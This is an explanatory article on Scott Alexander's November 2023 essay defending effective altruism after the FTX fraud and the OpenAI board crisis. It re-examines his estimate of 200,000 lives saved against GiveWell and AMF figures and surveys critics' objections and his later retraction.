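# Scott Alexander's "In Continued Defense of Effective Altruism"

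## The charges against effective altruism by November 2023

Scott Alexander published *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in late November 2023. Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The movement had a poor reputation that month. A New York jury had just convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its biggest donors, of fraud. Two OpenAI directors with roots in EA had then helped fire the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Alexander answered the critics with a list of what effective altruists had achieved, mostly in global health, animal welfare and AI safety. EA was still controversial in September 2026, when Scribner reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that senior figures in the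 Trump administration had made it a target.

### The movement and its defender

Two of EA's organisations are older than its name. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours advises people on careers that do good. Will MacAskill co-founded both while working towards a philosophy doctorate at Oxford. According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), he told the 80,000 Hours team in October 2011 that they needed a word for people who lived this way, since the one in use was "do-gooder" and "it sucks". Brainstorming produced "effective altruism". In February 2012 MacAskill, Toby Ord, Nick Beckstead and Michelle Hutchinson launched the Centre for Effective Altruism, which became the umbrella organisation for both groups, according to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, a hostile history.

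The movement's money and effort go mainly to three causes. In global health, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates what it costs a charity to save a life and directs donations accordingly, with much of the money going to malaria prevention. In animal welfare, campaigners press companies to stop keeping hens in cages and pigs in crates. The third cause is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects from pandemics, nuclear war or advanced AI. Many who put it first are longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-aligned grantmaker in 2023, funded all three causes. Most of its money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and it is now called Coefficient Giving.

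Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes under a pen name, had a personal stake in the charges. He had taken the Giving What We Can pledge and donated a kidney, and he writes in the post that the hospital staff did not seem surprised when he gave EA as one of his reasons. He refers to effective altruists as "we" and remembers when the movement was "three philosophers and few weird Bay Area nerds with a blog".

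### The FTX collapse

Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. It failed in November 2022, when customers rushed to withdraw deposits that had already gone to Alameda Research, his trading firm. A year later, traders were paying up to 65 cents on the dollar for the largest creditors' claims, as Roberts noted in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (2023). The amount customers finally recovered became clear only later.

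Bankman-Fried's ties to EA went beyond donations. In 2012 he had lunch with MacAskill, who became a moral adviser to him, according to Torres (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, a polemic by one of the movement's fiercest opponents. Bankman-Fried later served as a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism's American branch. In April 2018, EA-aligned employees at Alameda tried to force him out over his dishonesty and reckless risk-taking, according to Garrison Lovely's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* (2023), which retells a story first reported by Semafor. They lacked the power to remove him, resigned together, and warned the Centre not to trust him. He stayed on its board until 2019.

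Effective altruists were among the first to see what Bankman-Fried was like, and some of them quit their jobs over it. But the warning about him reached the movement's central organisation four years before the collapse, and the movement went on to embrace him as a donor.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it restructured so that it could raise capital, but the non-profit's board kept control. In its charter, OpenAI commits to making sure that artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone, and states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A later campaign letter, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, describes a legally enforceable duty to favour the public's interests over investors'. While directors of an ordinary company answer for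 its financial health, OpenAI's directors could sack a successful chief executive if they judged that the mission required it.

The board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three independent directors, who held no equity. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

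On Friday 17 November OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving. After a review, the other directors had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their oversight. They gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman. They expected him to stay at the company, but he resigned the same day.

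Over the weekend, investors and staff tried to bring Altman back. By Sunday he was back at headquarters, but the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), and venture investors were looking into legal action. "You did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI," the staff wrote, as quoted in Good Morning America's *4 days from fired to re-hired* (2023). Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, also signed and said he deeply regretted his part in the firing.

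Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. The new board consisted of former Salesforce co-CEO Bret Taylor, former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only member who remained from the old board. Altman formally returned as CEO on 29 November, as Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*.

Nobody outside the boardroom yet knew why Altman had been fired. The Los Angeles Times' *Five days of chaos* (2023) described the reason as "still not entirely clear" and noted speculation about safety and about Altman's outside ventures. Shear said that a "specific disagreement on safety" had not prompted the firing, but he had arrived afterward and was relaying what others had told him. Fuller accounts followed from December. Critics who judged EA's role in November 2023 therefore had to guess the board's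 motive.

### Was it an "EA board"?

Semafor counted three of the six board members, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, as people with "deep ties" to the movement, and described Sutskever's views on AI as broadly sympathetic to it. Lovely, a journalist who is himself an effective altruist, agreed about Toner and McCauley but disputed D'Angelo. Semafor's evidence on D'Angelo was that he had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company Asana, and voiced similar worries about AI. None of the long-standing effective altruists Lovely asked considered D'Angelo one of their own. Lovely also searched the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and found 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. Sutskever's worries about AI need not come from effective altruism, since Alan Turing worried about superintelligent machines long before the movement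 existed.

McCauley and Toner both had documented ties to effective altruism. McCauley sat on the Centre for Effective Altruism's British board, according to The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and had taken over the OpenAI board seat of Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder. Yet shortly before the crisis, an OpenAI spokesman told a reporter that no board member was an effective altruist. Lovely and the Daily Beast both rejected that statement.

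Lovely seems to have the better of the argument over D'Angelo. Two of the six directors could not fire anyone on their own. They needed Sutskever and D'Angelo, who had both co-founded companies worth billions and don't fit the picture of a sheltered idealist. Alexander counts less carefully than Lovely. His list of EA's accomplishments includes, not quite seriously, having "held majority control of OpenAI for one wild weekend". That is true only if at least one of those two men was on the EA side, and Alexander admits in a footnote that he is unsure how to count D'Angelo.

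### What the critics alleged

The most common complaint was incompetence. Semafor's reporters wrote of the movement's "strange detachment from practical expertise" and found its followers "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". Lovely answered that it made little sense to think two insular directors had infected two seasoned ones. He also pointed out that Semafor had not told its readers that $10 million of the $25 million it raised before its launch came from Bankman-Fried. Still, he agreed that the execution was botched and that EA would benefit from respecting experience more.

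Roberts, who edits Fortune's finance and crypto coverage, compared the scandals at FTX and OpenAI. He wrote that professions of altruism at FTX had been "flimflam to justify robbing people", but conceded that it was hard to know how much EA had contributed to the events at OpenAI. Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, was angrier. He said that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup" ("decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down), then OpenAI's board had destroyed $80 billion of value and "a shining star of American capitalism".

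Other writers attacked the ideas. The Daily Beast's columnist blamed a "reactionary ideology", the belief that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity, and concluded that a "tiny group of doomsayers hijacked OpenAI". An OpenAI executive had said that the firing was not a response to malfeasance, so the columnist reasoned that the complaint about candour must have been a pretext and the real motive ideological. But a board can lose trust in a chief executive who has committed no malfeasance, and the directors said this had happened. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published a similar argument in *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI*. Its columnist saw "little to dislike" in the theory of EA and blamed leaders "all too prone to ethical lapses".

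The charge of undue influence came earlier and rested on far more reporting. Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico in October 2023, described how Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had in effect created. Horizon fellows worked on AI or biosecurity for all three senators leading on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to CSET and, in 2023, $15.5 million to the RAND Corporation, whose chief executive was a trustee of the AI company Anthropic.

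Among the critics Bordelon quoted, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought that licences for advanced AI, which several people in the network favoured, would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, companies with financial and personal links to Moskovitz and his foundation. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called the fellowships a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden the rich firms and spare the small ones, and that nobody involved was after money. Horizon's director said that the programme pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs. But Bordelon found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic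 risks, though it also said that no particular worldview was required. The grants and placements are well documented, but we can only guess whether they displaced other work on AI, because that depends on what Congress would otherwise have done.

### A defence from the left, and the left's objections

On 23 November, before Alexander's essay appeared, the Australian economist John Quiggin published *In defence of effective altruism* (2023) on the academic blog Crooked Timber. He defended the idea but did not try to defend the movement, arguing that a claim is not false just because a bad man asserts it. He took the central premise to be that those who want to help poor people should give them what they most need, and the evidence suggests that this is usually money. A desperately poor family must choose between food today and a sewing machine that would raise its income next year, and it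 is better placed than any donor to choose. He allowed for exceptions, such as a village well, which no household can buy alone.

His readers soon objected that this was not what EA taught. One, Matt, said that effective altruists look for the most help per dollar anywhere in the world, a far more contentious rule, and that they often prefer bed nets and vaccines to cash. Another, Alex SL, accused them of a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a safe one under attack. According to Alex SL, the safe claim is that charity should not be wasteful, which everyone already believes, while the bold one leads to tunnel vision and to ends that justify the means. The writer Freddie deBoer made much the same objection, and Alexander later answered him at length. A third reader, MisterMr, compared rich donors to medieval merchants who bought absolution, arguing that if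 a fortune comes from exploiting people, returning a slice of it does not help them.

In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, called both EA and its pro-technology rival, "effective accelerationism", a "thin philosophical veneer" over Silicon Valley's old impulses. Lovely, who had some sympathy with the left's criticism, wrote that EA celebrates lone heroes and that FTX, which worshipped one man and had almost no institutional safeguards, showed how badly that could end.

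### Charges that contradict one another

These critics contradict each other, so they cannot all be right. Armstrong thought effective altruists wanted to slow AI down at the expense of American business. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) presented the same people as agents of Silicon Valley, working on policies that would favour it. Semafor portrayed effective altruists as out of their depth in a boardroom, while Raji described them as "so organized" that their opponents in Washington could not keep up. The post opens with caricatures of five such pairs of critics. In one, the right thinks effective altruists are woke extremists and the left thinks they are fascists.

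It is a good joke but a limited argument, because when two critics contradict each other, one of them may still be right. Some of the paired charges are also compatible. A movement can be good at placing fellows in Senate offices and bad at firing a chief executive, and Raji's point about licences was that a rule meant to restrain AI companies could also protect the largest of them. Alexander conceded that the critics agreed on two things, that effective altruists had endorsed Bankman-Fried and that they had bungled the "corporate coup" at OpenAI. The endorsement is well documented. The charge about OpenAI is fair as applied to Toner and McCauley, though they shared the decision with two men from outside the movement.

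## What the post argued and how it reached its numbers

Alexander published the post on Astral Codex Ten within days of Altman's return to OpenAI. It mentions the company's new board, and a reader shared it on the EA Forum on 29 November 2023. After the joke about critics who contradict each other, Alexander lists 26 achievements. He then compares the number of lives EA has saved with the number of deaths from some well-known causes in America, explains why he thinks the public hasn't noticed, and replies to people who see the malaria work as a distraction from EA's more speculative causes. Most of the evidence is in 18 footnotes, several of which show the arithmetic so readers can redo it.

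### What he counted, and who got the credit

The argument relies most on the first item under global health, the claim that EA has saved about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria. Alexander also lists 25 million treatments for parasitic worms, clean drinking water for 5 million people, support for trials of two malaria vaccines, research into other vaccines, and economic advice in Ethiopia, India, Rwanda and elsewhere. Under animal welfare he credits the movement with moving 400 million chickens out of cages, freeing 500,000 pigs from tiny crates, and getting 3,000 companies to promise lower-cruelty meat. Eleven items concern AI. The remaining six are varied and include helping DNA companies avoid selling bioweapons to terrorists, donating kidneys, and backing the YIMBY movement, which campaigns for more housing.

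Alexander counts an achievement as EA's if the movement "either provided the funding or did the work". EA can therefore claim projects it funded but outsiders carried out, as well as projects its members carried out while someone else paid them. The rule does not account for counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without EA. GiveWell (2021), whose estimates Alexander uses for much of his arithmetic, does try to account for it. When it calculates the cost of saving a life with mosquito nets, it considers whether someone else would have handed out the nets anyway.

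Alexander also admits to "slightly conflating EA, rationalism, and AI doomerism". Rationalism here means a largely online community that tries to reason better and overlaps with EA. AI doomerism is the belief that advanced AI could well end in disaster. The conflation matters little for the malaria figures but a good deal for the AI items, because a researcher can worry about AI without being an effective altruist.

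### The 200,000 lives

Alexander reached 200,000 by adding two estimates and rounding loosely. The larger is the 185,000 deaths that the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that buys insecticide-treated bed nets, expects to prevent. He treats AMF as mainly an EA project because about $90 million of the roughly $100 million it receives each year comes through GiveWell. The second estimate is for Malaria Consortium, which gives young children preventive medicine during the rainy season. GiveWell estimates that preventing a death this way costs $5,000, and Alexander believed that EA had given about $100 million a year for several years, enough to save 20,000 people a year.

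The figure from the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) is a forecast. AMF's *2023 Round up and update* (2023) puts the expected number of deaths prevented at 185,000 once all the nets AMF has funded, or has the money to fund, have been distributed and used. About 40,000 of those, plus or minus 20%, are attributed to 85 million nets that AMF and its partners had not quite finished distributing at the end of 2023. Another 26 million nets were due to follow in 2024 and 2025. Alexander wrote that EA had "saved" these people, but many of the deaths the nets were expected to prevent were still in the future.

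The number also includes every death prevented by nets that AMF funded, even though others helped to deliver them. AMF tells donors that $2 funds a net, while GiveWell estimates that buying and distributing one costs $5. Most of the difference seems to be delivery. In the distributions that AMF announced in 2023, partners such as the Global Fund and the US President's Malaria Initiative paid to ship and hand out the nets. AMF had raised $548 million by the end of that year, so its figure of 185,000 deaths prevented works out at just under $3,000 each. At GiveWell's $5,500, the same money would save about 100,000 people. The two organisations largely agree on how well nets work. AMF's figures imply one death prevented for every 1,350 nets, and GiveWell's imply one for every 1,100.

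Alexander understated Malaria Consortium's contribution. Its preventive medicine received $116 million through GiveWell in 2021 and, according to GiveWell (2023), $123 million in 2022. In advice to donors published about a week before the post, GiveWell (2023) put the funding so far at about $400 million. At $5,000 per life saved, that comes to 80,000 lives, which would have raised his total to 265,000.

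A sounder calculation of the total starts with GiveWell's July 2023 estimate that the $748 million it had directed to its life-saving top charities from 2009 to 2021 would save about 159,000 people, some of them through vitamin A supplements and childhood vaccination. The same four programmes received another $303 million in 2022, which adds about 64,000 at GiveWell's estimated cost per life saved. The total of 223,000 reflects GiveWell's attempt to discount for what other funders would have done. These are forecasts too, but 200,000 is a fair round number for the lives that GiveWell's donors had paid to save by early 2023.

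It is less clear whether all of that should be credited to EA. Open Philanthropy supplied 51% of the money GiveWell raised in 2021, and EA groups supplied 3%. Nearly all the rest came from individual donors, many of whom may never have called themselves effective altruists.

All these sums depend on the cost of saving a life, which nobody can observe directly. GiveWell estimates it with a model and calls such figures "rough estimates". In Burkina Faso a season's medicine costs about $6 a child, and GiveWell estimates that it prevents one death for every 270 children treated, or about $1,600 per death prevented. The real cost is higher because another donor might have paid for some of those children, and the average rises further once it includes countries where malaria kills fewer children. Two grants from March 2020 came out at $2,000 a life in Burkina Faso and $8,000 in Chad. GiveWell's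 *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) gives a range of $2,000 to $7,000 for the medicine, depending on the place. The $5,000 is an average across GiveWell's life-saving programmes, and the last grant it makes costs about $7,500 a life.

### Fifty thousand a year, and a check against history

For the yearly figure, Alexander divided GiveWell's "total money moved for last year" by its cost per life saved and got about 50,000. He doesn't give the inputs. GiveWell had not yet published its total for 2022. At $5,000 per life, the $518 million it directed to charities in 2021 would save more than 100,000 lives, and the $244 million from 2020 would save about 49,000. A paper for GiveWell's board also gives 50,000, but uses $500 million at $10,000 per life. The method is crude, since some of GiveWell's money goes to programmes such as cash transfers, whose main aim is not to save lives. The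 result is still cautious, because the four life-saving programmes alone come to about 64,000 lives for 2022.

Alexander then checked his total against the history of malaria. He writes that deaths fell from about 1 million to 600,000 between 2000 and 2015, mostly because of bed nets, so EA's biggest year would account for about 10% of "the yearly decline". He seems to mean that malaria was killing 400,000 fewer people a year by 2015 than in 2000, and that EA at its peak prevents about 40,000 deaths a year. The wording is confusing because the average drop from one year to the next was only about 27,000, and a tenth of that is far below what he claims for EA.

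Malaria deaths did fall. WHO's *World Malaria Report 2015 Summary* (2016) gives lower death tolls but almost the same drop, from 839,000 to 438,000. Over those years, the share of people at risk in sub-Saharan Africa who slept under a treated net rose from less than 2% to 55%. WHO attributes 70% of the reduction in African cases to nets, indoor spraying and better drugs together.

But EA had little to do with this progress against malaria. GiveWell moved only $1.5 million in 2010, and it began funding Malaria Consortium's preventive medicine only in 2017, according to GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — SMC Renewals in Nigeria, Burkina Faso, Chad and Togo*. Governments and international bodies paid for most of the progress, and by 2014 the world was spending $2.5 billion a year on malaria. Alexander's check can therefore show only that his figure is about the right size, which it is. In 2021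 GiveWell directed about $235 million to nets and preventive medicine, or 9% of the world's 2014 spending. If money still buys about as much as it did then, that should prevent about a tenth as many deaths as the 2014 spending did.

### The rougher guesses

For the smaller items Alexander often had little to go on, and he usually admits it.

| Claim | Starting point | What Alexander did with it |
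|---|---|---|
| 25 million worm infections treated | $50 million in grants, at about $1 a child | Took off half for overhead, "arbitrarily" |
| Clean water for 5 million people | A grant to expand a programme from 4 million people to 9.5 million | Counted roughly the increase |
| 400 million chickens out of cages | A count of 800 million | Took half, because some of the groups involved had no tie to EA |
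| 500,000 pigs out of crates | One source with 700,000, another with 300,000 to 500,000 | Compromised |
| A "significant fraction" of nuclear-risk funding in Washington | $40 million a year in private money | Guessed that one EA fund gives between 2.5% and 25% of it |
| A few hundred kidneys | About 5,000 donations to strangers since EA began | Guessed that 5% to 10% of the donors were effective altruists |

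For the nuclear item, Alexander didn't know how much Longview Philanthropy's fund gave away. He reasoned that a fund with two managers must give away enough to justify their salaries, and he found one grant of $1.6 million. He called the kidney figure "a wild guess". He knew of about five effective altruists who had donated, and the journalist Dylan Matthews had told him, or written, that one of Matthews's articles inspired between a dozen and a few dozen more.

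The water item has the same problem as the bed net item, because it counts an expansion that the grant was meant to pay for. The worm item counts treatments, and Alexander notes that researchers dispute how much good deworming does. He also applies his rule for credit unevenly. He gives effective altruism half credit for the chickens but full credit for the pigs because Open Philanthropy was the biggest single donor to Proposition 12, a California ballot measure on the confinement of farm animals. These problems don't weaken his main argument, which depends only on the malaria figures.

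### The AI items

The AI items can't be added up in this way because they concern techniques, companies and influence. The footnotes support them mainly by naming effective altruists who took part.

Alexander credits EA with developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate as better. He describes it as "widely considered the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT". At least two of the original paper's six authors were effective altruists, including the lead author, Paul Christiano, who found the first human raters among rationalists and effective altruists. Alexander also credits EA with RLAIF, a variant in which an AI model does the rating, and with the foundations of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He recognised at least eight effective altruists among the RLAIF paper's authors and four on Anthropic's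 interpretability team, including its leader, Chris Olah.

He writes that EA founded the field of AI safety and built it up until scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it. He also credits EA with helping convince OpenAI to put 20% of its resources into a team working on aligning future superintelligences, and with getting OpenAI and other companies to let ARC Evals, an outside testing group, check their models for dangerous behaviour before release. In one version of the post the companies "commit to" a set of tests, while in an excerpt that a reader posted on 30 November they "work with" the group. Besides the seats on OpenAI's board, Alexander lists Anthropic, a "$30 billion company" that he writes EA helped to found and still controlled.

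The last few items are political. Alexander lists Politico's report on EA's influence in Washington as an achievement, though it was written as an exposé. He thinks EA "probably" helped the Biden administration with its AI safety measures, but claims no inside knowledge. He also credits EA with helping the British government create its Frontier AI Taskforce. He says EA has won "the PR war", citing a recent poll in which 70% of American voters said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

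### From the list to a defence

Alexander argues from the malaria figures by first making a claim he knows is false. He writes that effective altruists have recently ended gun violence in the United States, cured AIDS and melanoma, and prevented an attack on the scale of 9/11. He then concedes that they have done none of this, but says they have saved as many lives as if they had. His figures are 20,000 deaths a year from gun violence, 13,000 from AIDS and 8,000 from melanoma, plus the 3,000 people killed on 9/11. These add up to 44,000, compared with the 50,000 lives he credits EA with saving.

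The comparison assumes that the 50,000 figure is about right and that a death in Burkina Faso matters as much as one in Ohio. Anyone who accepts both assumptions and would celebrate a cure for AIDS should be at least as impressed by what GiveWell's donors have paid for. Including 9/11 in a yearly total is odd, but the comparison works without it. Counting years of life instead of deaths would favor EA even more, because GiveWell's top charities mainly prevent the deaths of young children. But the comparison counts only benefits, so it can't show that EA's net effect is positive.

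Alexander argues that people talk about boardrooms and not about malaria because EA looks for problems that others neglect, so its successes happen where few people are looking. It reaches the news only when it runs into something the public already cares about, and he thinks that happens only "when we screw up". If he is right, a run of bad headlines is weak evidence about EA's record, because even a very good movement that worked on neglected problems would get them. The criticisms in those headlines could still be true. He also overstates the point, since he jokes in the same post about the times "when everyone fawns over us" and expects EA to become popular again.

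Alexander next argues that the more an organisation does, the more likely it is that one of its people "goes rogue", and that political parties, big companies and major religions all have episodes they regret. This does show that a scandal alone isn't enough to condemn a movement. He also suggests that EA's ratio of accomplishments to scandals is as good as any of theirs, "maybe better", but he doesn't try to count either. A fair comparison would also have to allow for size, since EA is much smaller than the Democratic Party or a major religion. "Goes rogue" also describes Bankman-Fried better than it describes the people who received a warning about him in 2018. Alexander calls the failures "comparatively minor" in a passage that includes a sentence he later retracted.

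Some critics say that global health is a distraction from EA's real concerns, animal rights and the far future. Alexander replies that they should then be doubly impressed, since EA saved all those people without even concentrating on it. More seriously, he compares EA to the Democratic Party, which supports both gun control and abortion rights without using either to hide the other. He thinks the same few people care about both malaria and human extinction because they share a habit of working out logically which causes matter most, which leads them to some popular causes and some unpopular ones. He is also proud of the AI work and doesn't want readers to excuse it just because EA also provides bed nets.

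If that account is right, it answers the charge of bad faith, but it doesn't show that the conclusions about AI are correct. Researchers can check a claim about malaria medicine against trials and death rates, but they have nothing comparable for the chance of human extinction. The claim that only a "tiny handful" of people can care about deaths from tropical disease is also hard to believe, because AMF alone had received money from more than 200,000 people, and most of the world's spending on malaria came from outside EA.

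In the boldest part of the defence, Alexander writes that his "first, second, and so on to hundredth priorities" are to protect the movement and help it grow. After that he will "grudgingly admit" its mistakes and look for ways to make fewer of them, but not if this carries any risk of "killing the goose that lays the golden eggs". This ranking makes sense if EA does enormous good that nobody else would do, and if public self-criticism endangers it. But correcting mistakes often protects a movement. If the Centre for Effective Altruism had acted on the warning about Bankman-Fried, the movement might have had much less to defend in November 2023. Almost any serious reform carries some risk, so a rule against "any risk" would allow very few.

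## Objections, a retraction and Alexander's replies

Many effective altruists liked the post. In the EA Forum thread about it, Geoffrey Miller called it a great introduction for people who had become "semi-skeptical" because of FTX and OpenAI. The thread also contains some careful criticism, much of it from people who thought EA had done more good than harm but that the post hadn't shown it.

### What the list left out

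A commenter who posts as titotal complained that, apart from FTX and the OpenAI mess, the article listed only good things. It left out the scandals over sexual harassment and racism, "cultish experiences" at Leverage (a research group with ties to the early movement), and an alleged abuse of power at Nonlinear (a small EA organisation). According to later comments, Alexander had counted a few hundred kidney donations and some online prediction markets as achievements, so to be fair he should either include the smaller scandals or count only the very large items on both sides.

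One reader defended the omission because these episodes were many orders of magnitude smaller than the other things under discussion. Another replied that the kidney donations Alexander lists are also that much smaller. The complaint about the omission is fair, but including the episodes would change little because Alexander's case rests mainly on the malaria figures.

The scandals matter more as evidence about who rises in the movement. One commenter said that Leverage had once placed people in the top two jobs at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Another recalled that the Centre's board eventually stepped in, and took this as a sign that the movement could correct itself. A third said they had never seen serious evidence that misconduct was more common in EA than elsewhere, which a charge against the movement as a whole would require.

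The other, much bigger omission titotal raised is EA's role in helping OpenAI get started, which titotal said many people in AI consider a big mistake. Alexander mentions this only in a footnote, where he explains that Open Philanthropy got its board seat by supporting OpenAI while it was still a non-profit. He credits EA with the seat but doesn't ask what the support itself did. OpenAI had richer backers and might have grown just as fast without Open Philanthropy. But anyone who uses this counterfactual argument to reduce EA's share of the blame has to let critics apply it to EA's successes too.

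titotal did so. Without EA, many of the same people would still have given money away, perhaps through a movement devoted only to evidence-based global health, and that movement might have saved even more lives. GiveWell's discount for what other funders would have done doesn't cover this, because titotal was asking whether GiveWell's own donors would have paid for the nets with no EA movement around them. Some surely would, since GiveWell was directing money to charities before EA had a name. But about half of its money in 2021 came from Open Philanthropy, and nobody can say what Moskovitz and Tuna would have funded in a world without effective altruists. For the malaria work, 200,000 is closer to a ceiling on what the movement added than to a central estimate.

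The philosopher Leif Wenar challenged this kind of accounting on different grounds in a 2024 essay on the harms of aid. Crooked Timber's *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024) relays a fellow philosopher Pettigrew's summary of the essay's two arguments. The first is that the charities GiveWell recommends have bad consequences as well as good ones. The second is that nobody can be sure which consequences will follow, so charity evaluators have sometimes stopped endorsing a charity. Both arguments apply to any count of lives saved, including Alexander's, though Wenar may not have had Alexander's post in mind. Crooked Timber's writer agrees with Pettigrew that neither argument is enough to undermine a continued commitment.

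Neither argument includes an estimate of how much to subtract from the total. Uncertainty alone makes the total less precise but doesn't reduce it. A trial that counts deaths from all causes already includes any fatal harm to the children who sleep under the nets, but it would miss slower damage, such as a health service coming to depend on foreign donors.

### By the movement's own priorities

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who works on AI risk, objected on 1 December that the post fails by the standards of many leading effective altruists. Saving 200,000 of the world's 8 billion people is equivalent to lowering the risk of human extinction by about one chance in 40,000, even counting only people alive today. If future people together matter a hundred times as much as everyone alive today, it is equivalent to lowering the risk by about one chance in four million.

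Lifland had some evidence that EA's leaders put the long term first. In 2019 they wanted 54% of the movement's resources to go to long-term causes, including 31% for AI alone, and 24% to short-term ones. In a 2023 survey of staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, 23 of 30 said existential risk from AI should be a top priority, though only 13 called it the biggest issue facing humanity.

For anyone with those priorities, the firing of Sam Altman could matter more than all the bed nets if it made a leading AI company even very slightly safer or more reckless. Lifland thought the effect was probably that large, but he couldn't tell whether it was good or bad. He was also puzzled that Alexander listed the weekend of control over OpenAI among the accomplishments and later listed the firing among the screw-ups.

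Lifland had similar doubts about other AI items. People in AI safety disagree about whether RLHF and the founding of Anthropic have helped, since both may have sped up the technology they were meant to make safe. The post barely compares the size of one item with another, or with the possible harms. He thought EA had more likely than not been good for the world, but that the post didn't make a solid case for it.

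Ben West replied on 4 December that the people Alexander wanted to persuade would have "completely bounced off" a post written in that language. He thought Alexander was telling critics such as the journalist Ezra Klein that EA does well even on their own assumptions, and he saw nothing wrong with arguing from premises one doesn't share. But he thought a caveat would have helped to warn off readers who think small changes in existential risk outweigh nearly everything else.

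Lifland mostly agreed about the audience. But the post was titled as a defence of effective altruism, which to him implied that EA had succeeded on its own terms, and longtermists were sharing it on Twitter without a caveat about its audience. He compared it to somebody writing a "libertarian case" for a movement with few libertarians in it. He thought this was fine if the movement's members could accept the arguments too, but he was uncomfortable if the case depended on something its leading figures would reject. He thought EA's leading figures might reject one of the post's most important claims.

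West's reading fits the middle of the post, with its comparisons to gun violence and AIDS, but not the AI items, many of which EA's critics wouldn't count as benefits, or the passage where Alexander says he is proud of all of it. Lifland's objection therefore holds if the post is read as a verdict on EA, but it is much weaker if the post is read as a reminder to people who had forgotten about malaria.

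### Safety or power

Commenters also disagreed about how many of the achievements amounted to gaining power. One said the list was largely about effective altruists getting into positions of power, which would make the scandals relevant as evidence of how they might use it. A second commenter went through all 26 items and found three that fit this description, all about AI: the OpenAI board seats, control of Anthropic and influence over legislation. The first commenter then went through the AI section again and counted eight of its 11 items.

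The two commenters disagreed over five items: the founding of the AI safety field, OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its resources, the ARC Evals testing, the Biden administration's measures and the British taskforce. The second commenter compared founding a field to Marx founding communism, which gives Marx no power today. The first replied that anyone who feared EA might do harm as communism had would move much of the AI list to the concerns column.

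The dispute is over whether influence counts as an achievement before it has produced anything. A safety test, for instance, makes AI safer only if a company would hold back or change a model that failed it. Either way, only two of the 11 items describe technical work on AI. One is RLHF, whose value Lifland called controversial, and the other combines RLAIF with interpretability.

### The sentence Alexander took back

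Alexander had written in the post that the failures over FTX and OpenAI were bad, but that he wasn't sure they "cancel out the effect of saving one life, let alone 200,000". Lifland thought this was silly even by ordinary estimates of the value of a life. On 4 December Alexander retracted the sentence in Astral Codex Ten's *Mistakes*, a numbered list of his errors, after a friend convinced him that it was an unfair exaggeration. He wrote that destroying $5 billion to $10 billion is "pretty bad" by every exchange rate between money and lives, and that the true harm is greater than the financial loss because fraud also damages social trust. He did not retract the figure of 200,000 lives or the claim that EA's screw-ups were "comparatively minor".

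Alexander didn't name his exchange rates or do the conversion, so the calculation below uses two common rates, one about 2,000 times the other.

| Exchange rate | Loss of $5 billion | Loss of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 a life, the cost of saving one through GiveWell's charities | 1 million lives | 2 million lives |
| Roughly $10 million a life, the value US agencies use when they assess safety rules | 500 lives | 1,000 lives |

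At either rate, the loss outweighs one life many times over, so Alexander was right to retract. It outweighs 200,000 lives only if the rate is below $25,000 a life for the smaller loss, or $50,000 for the larger.

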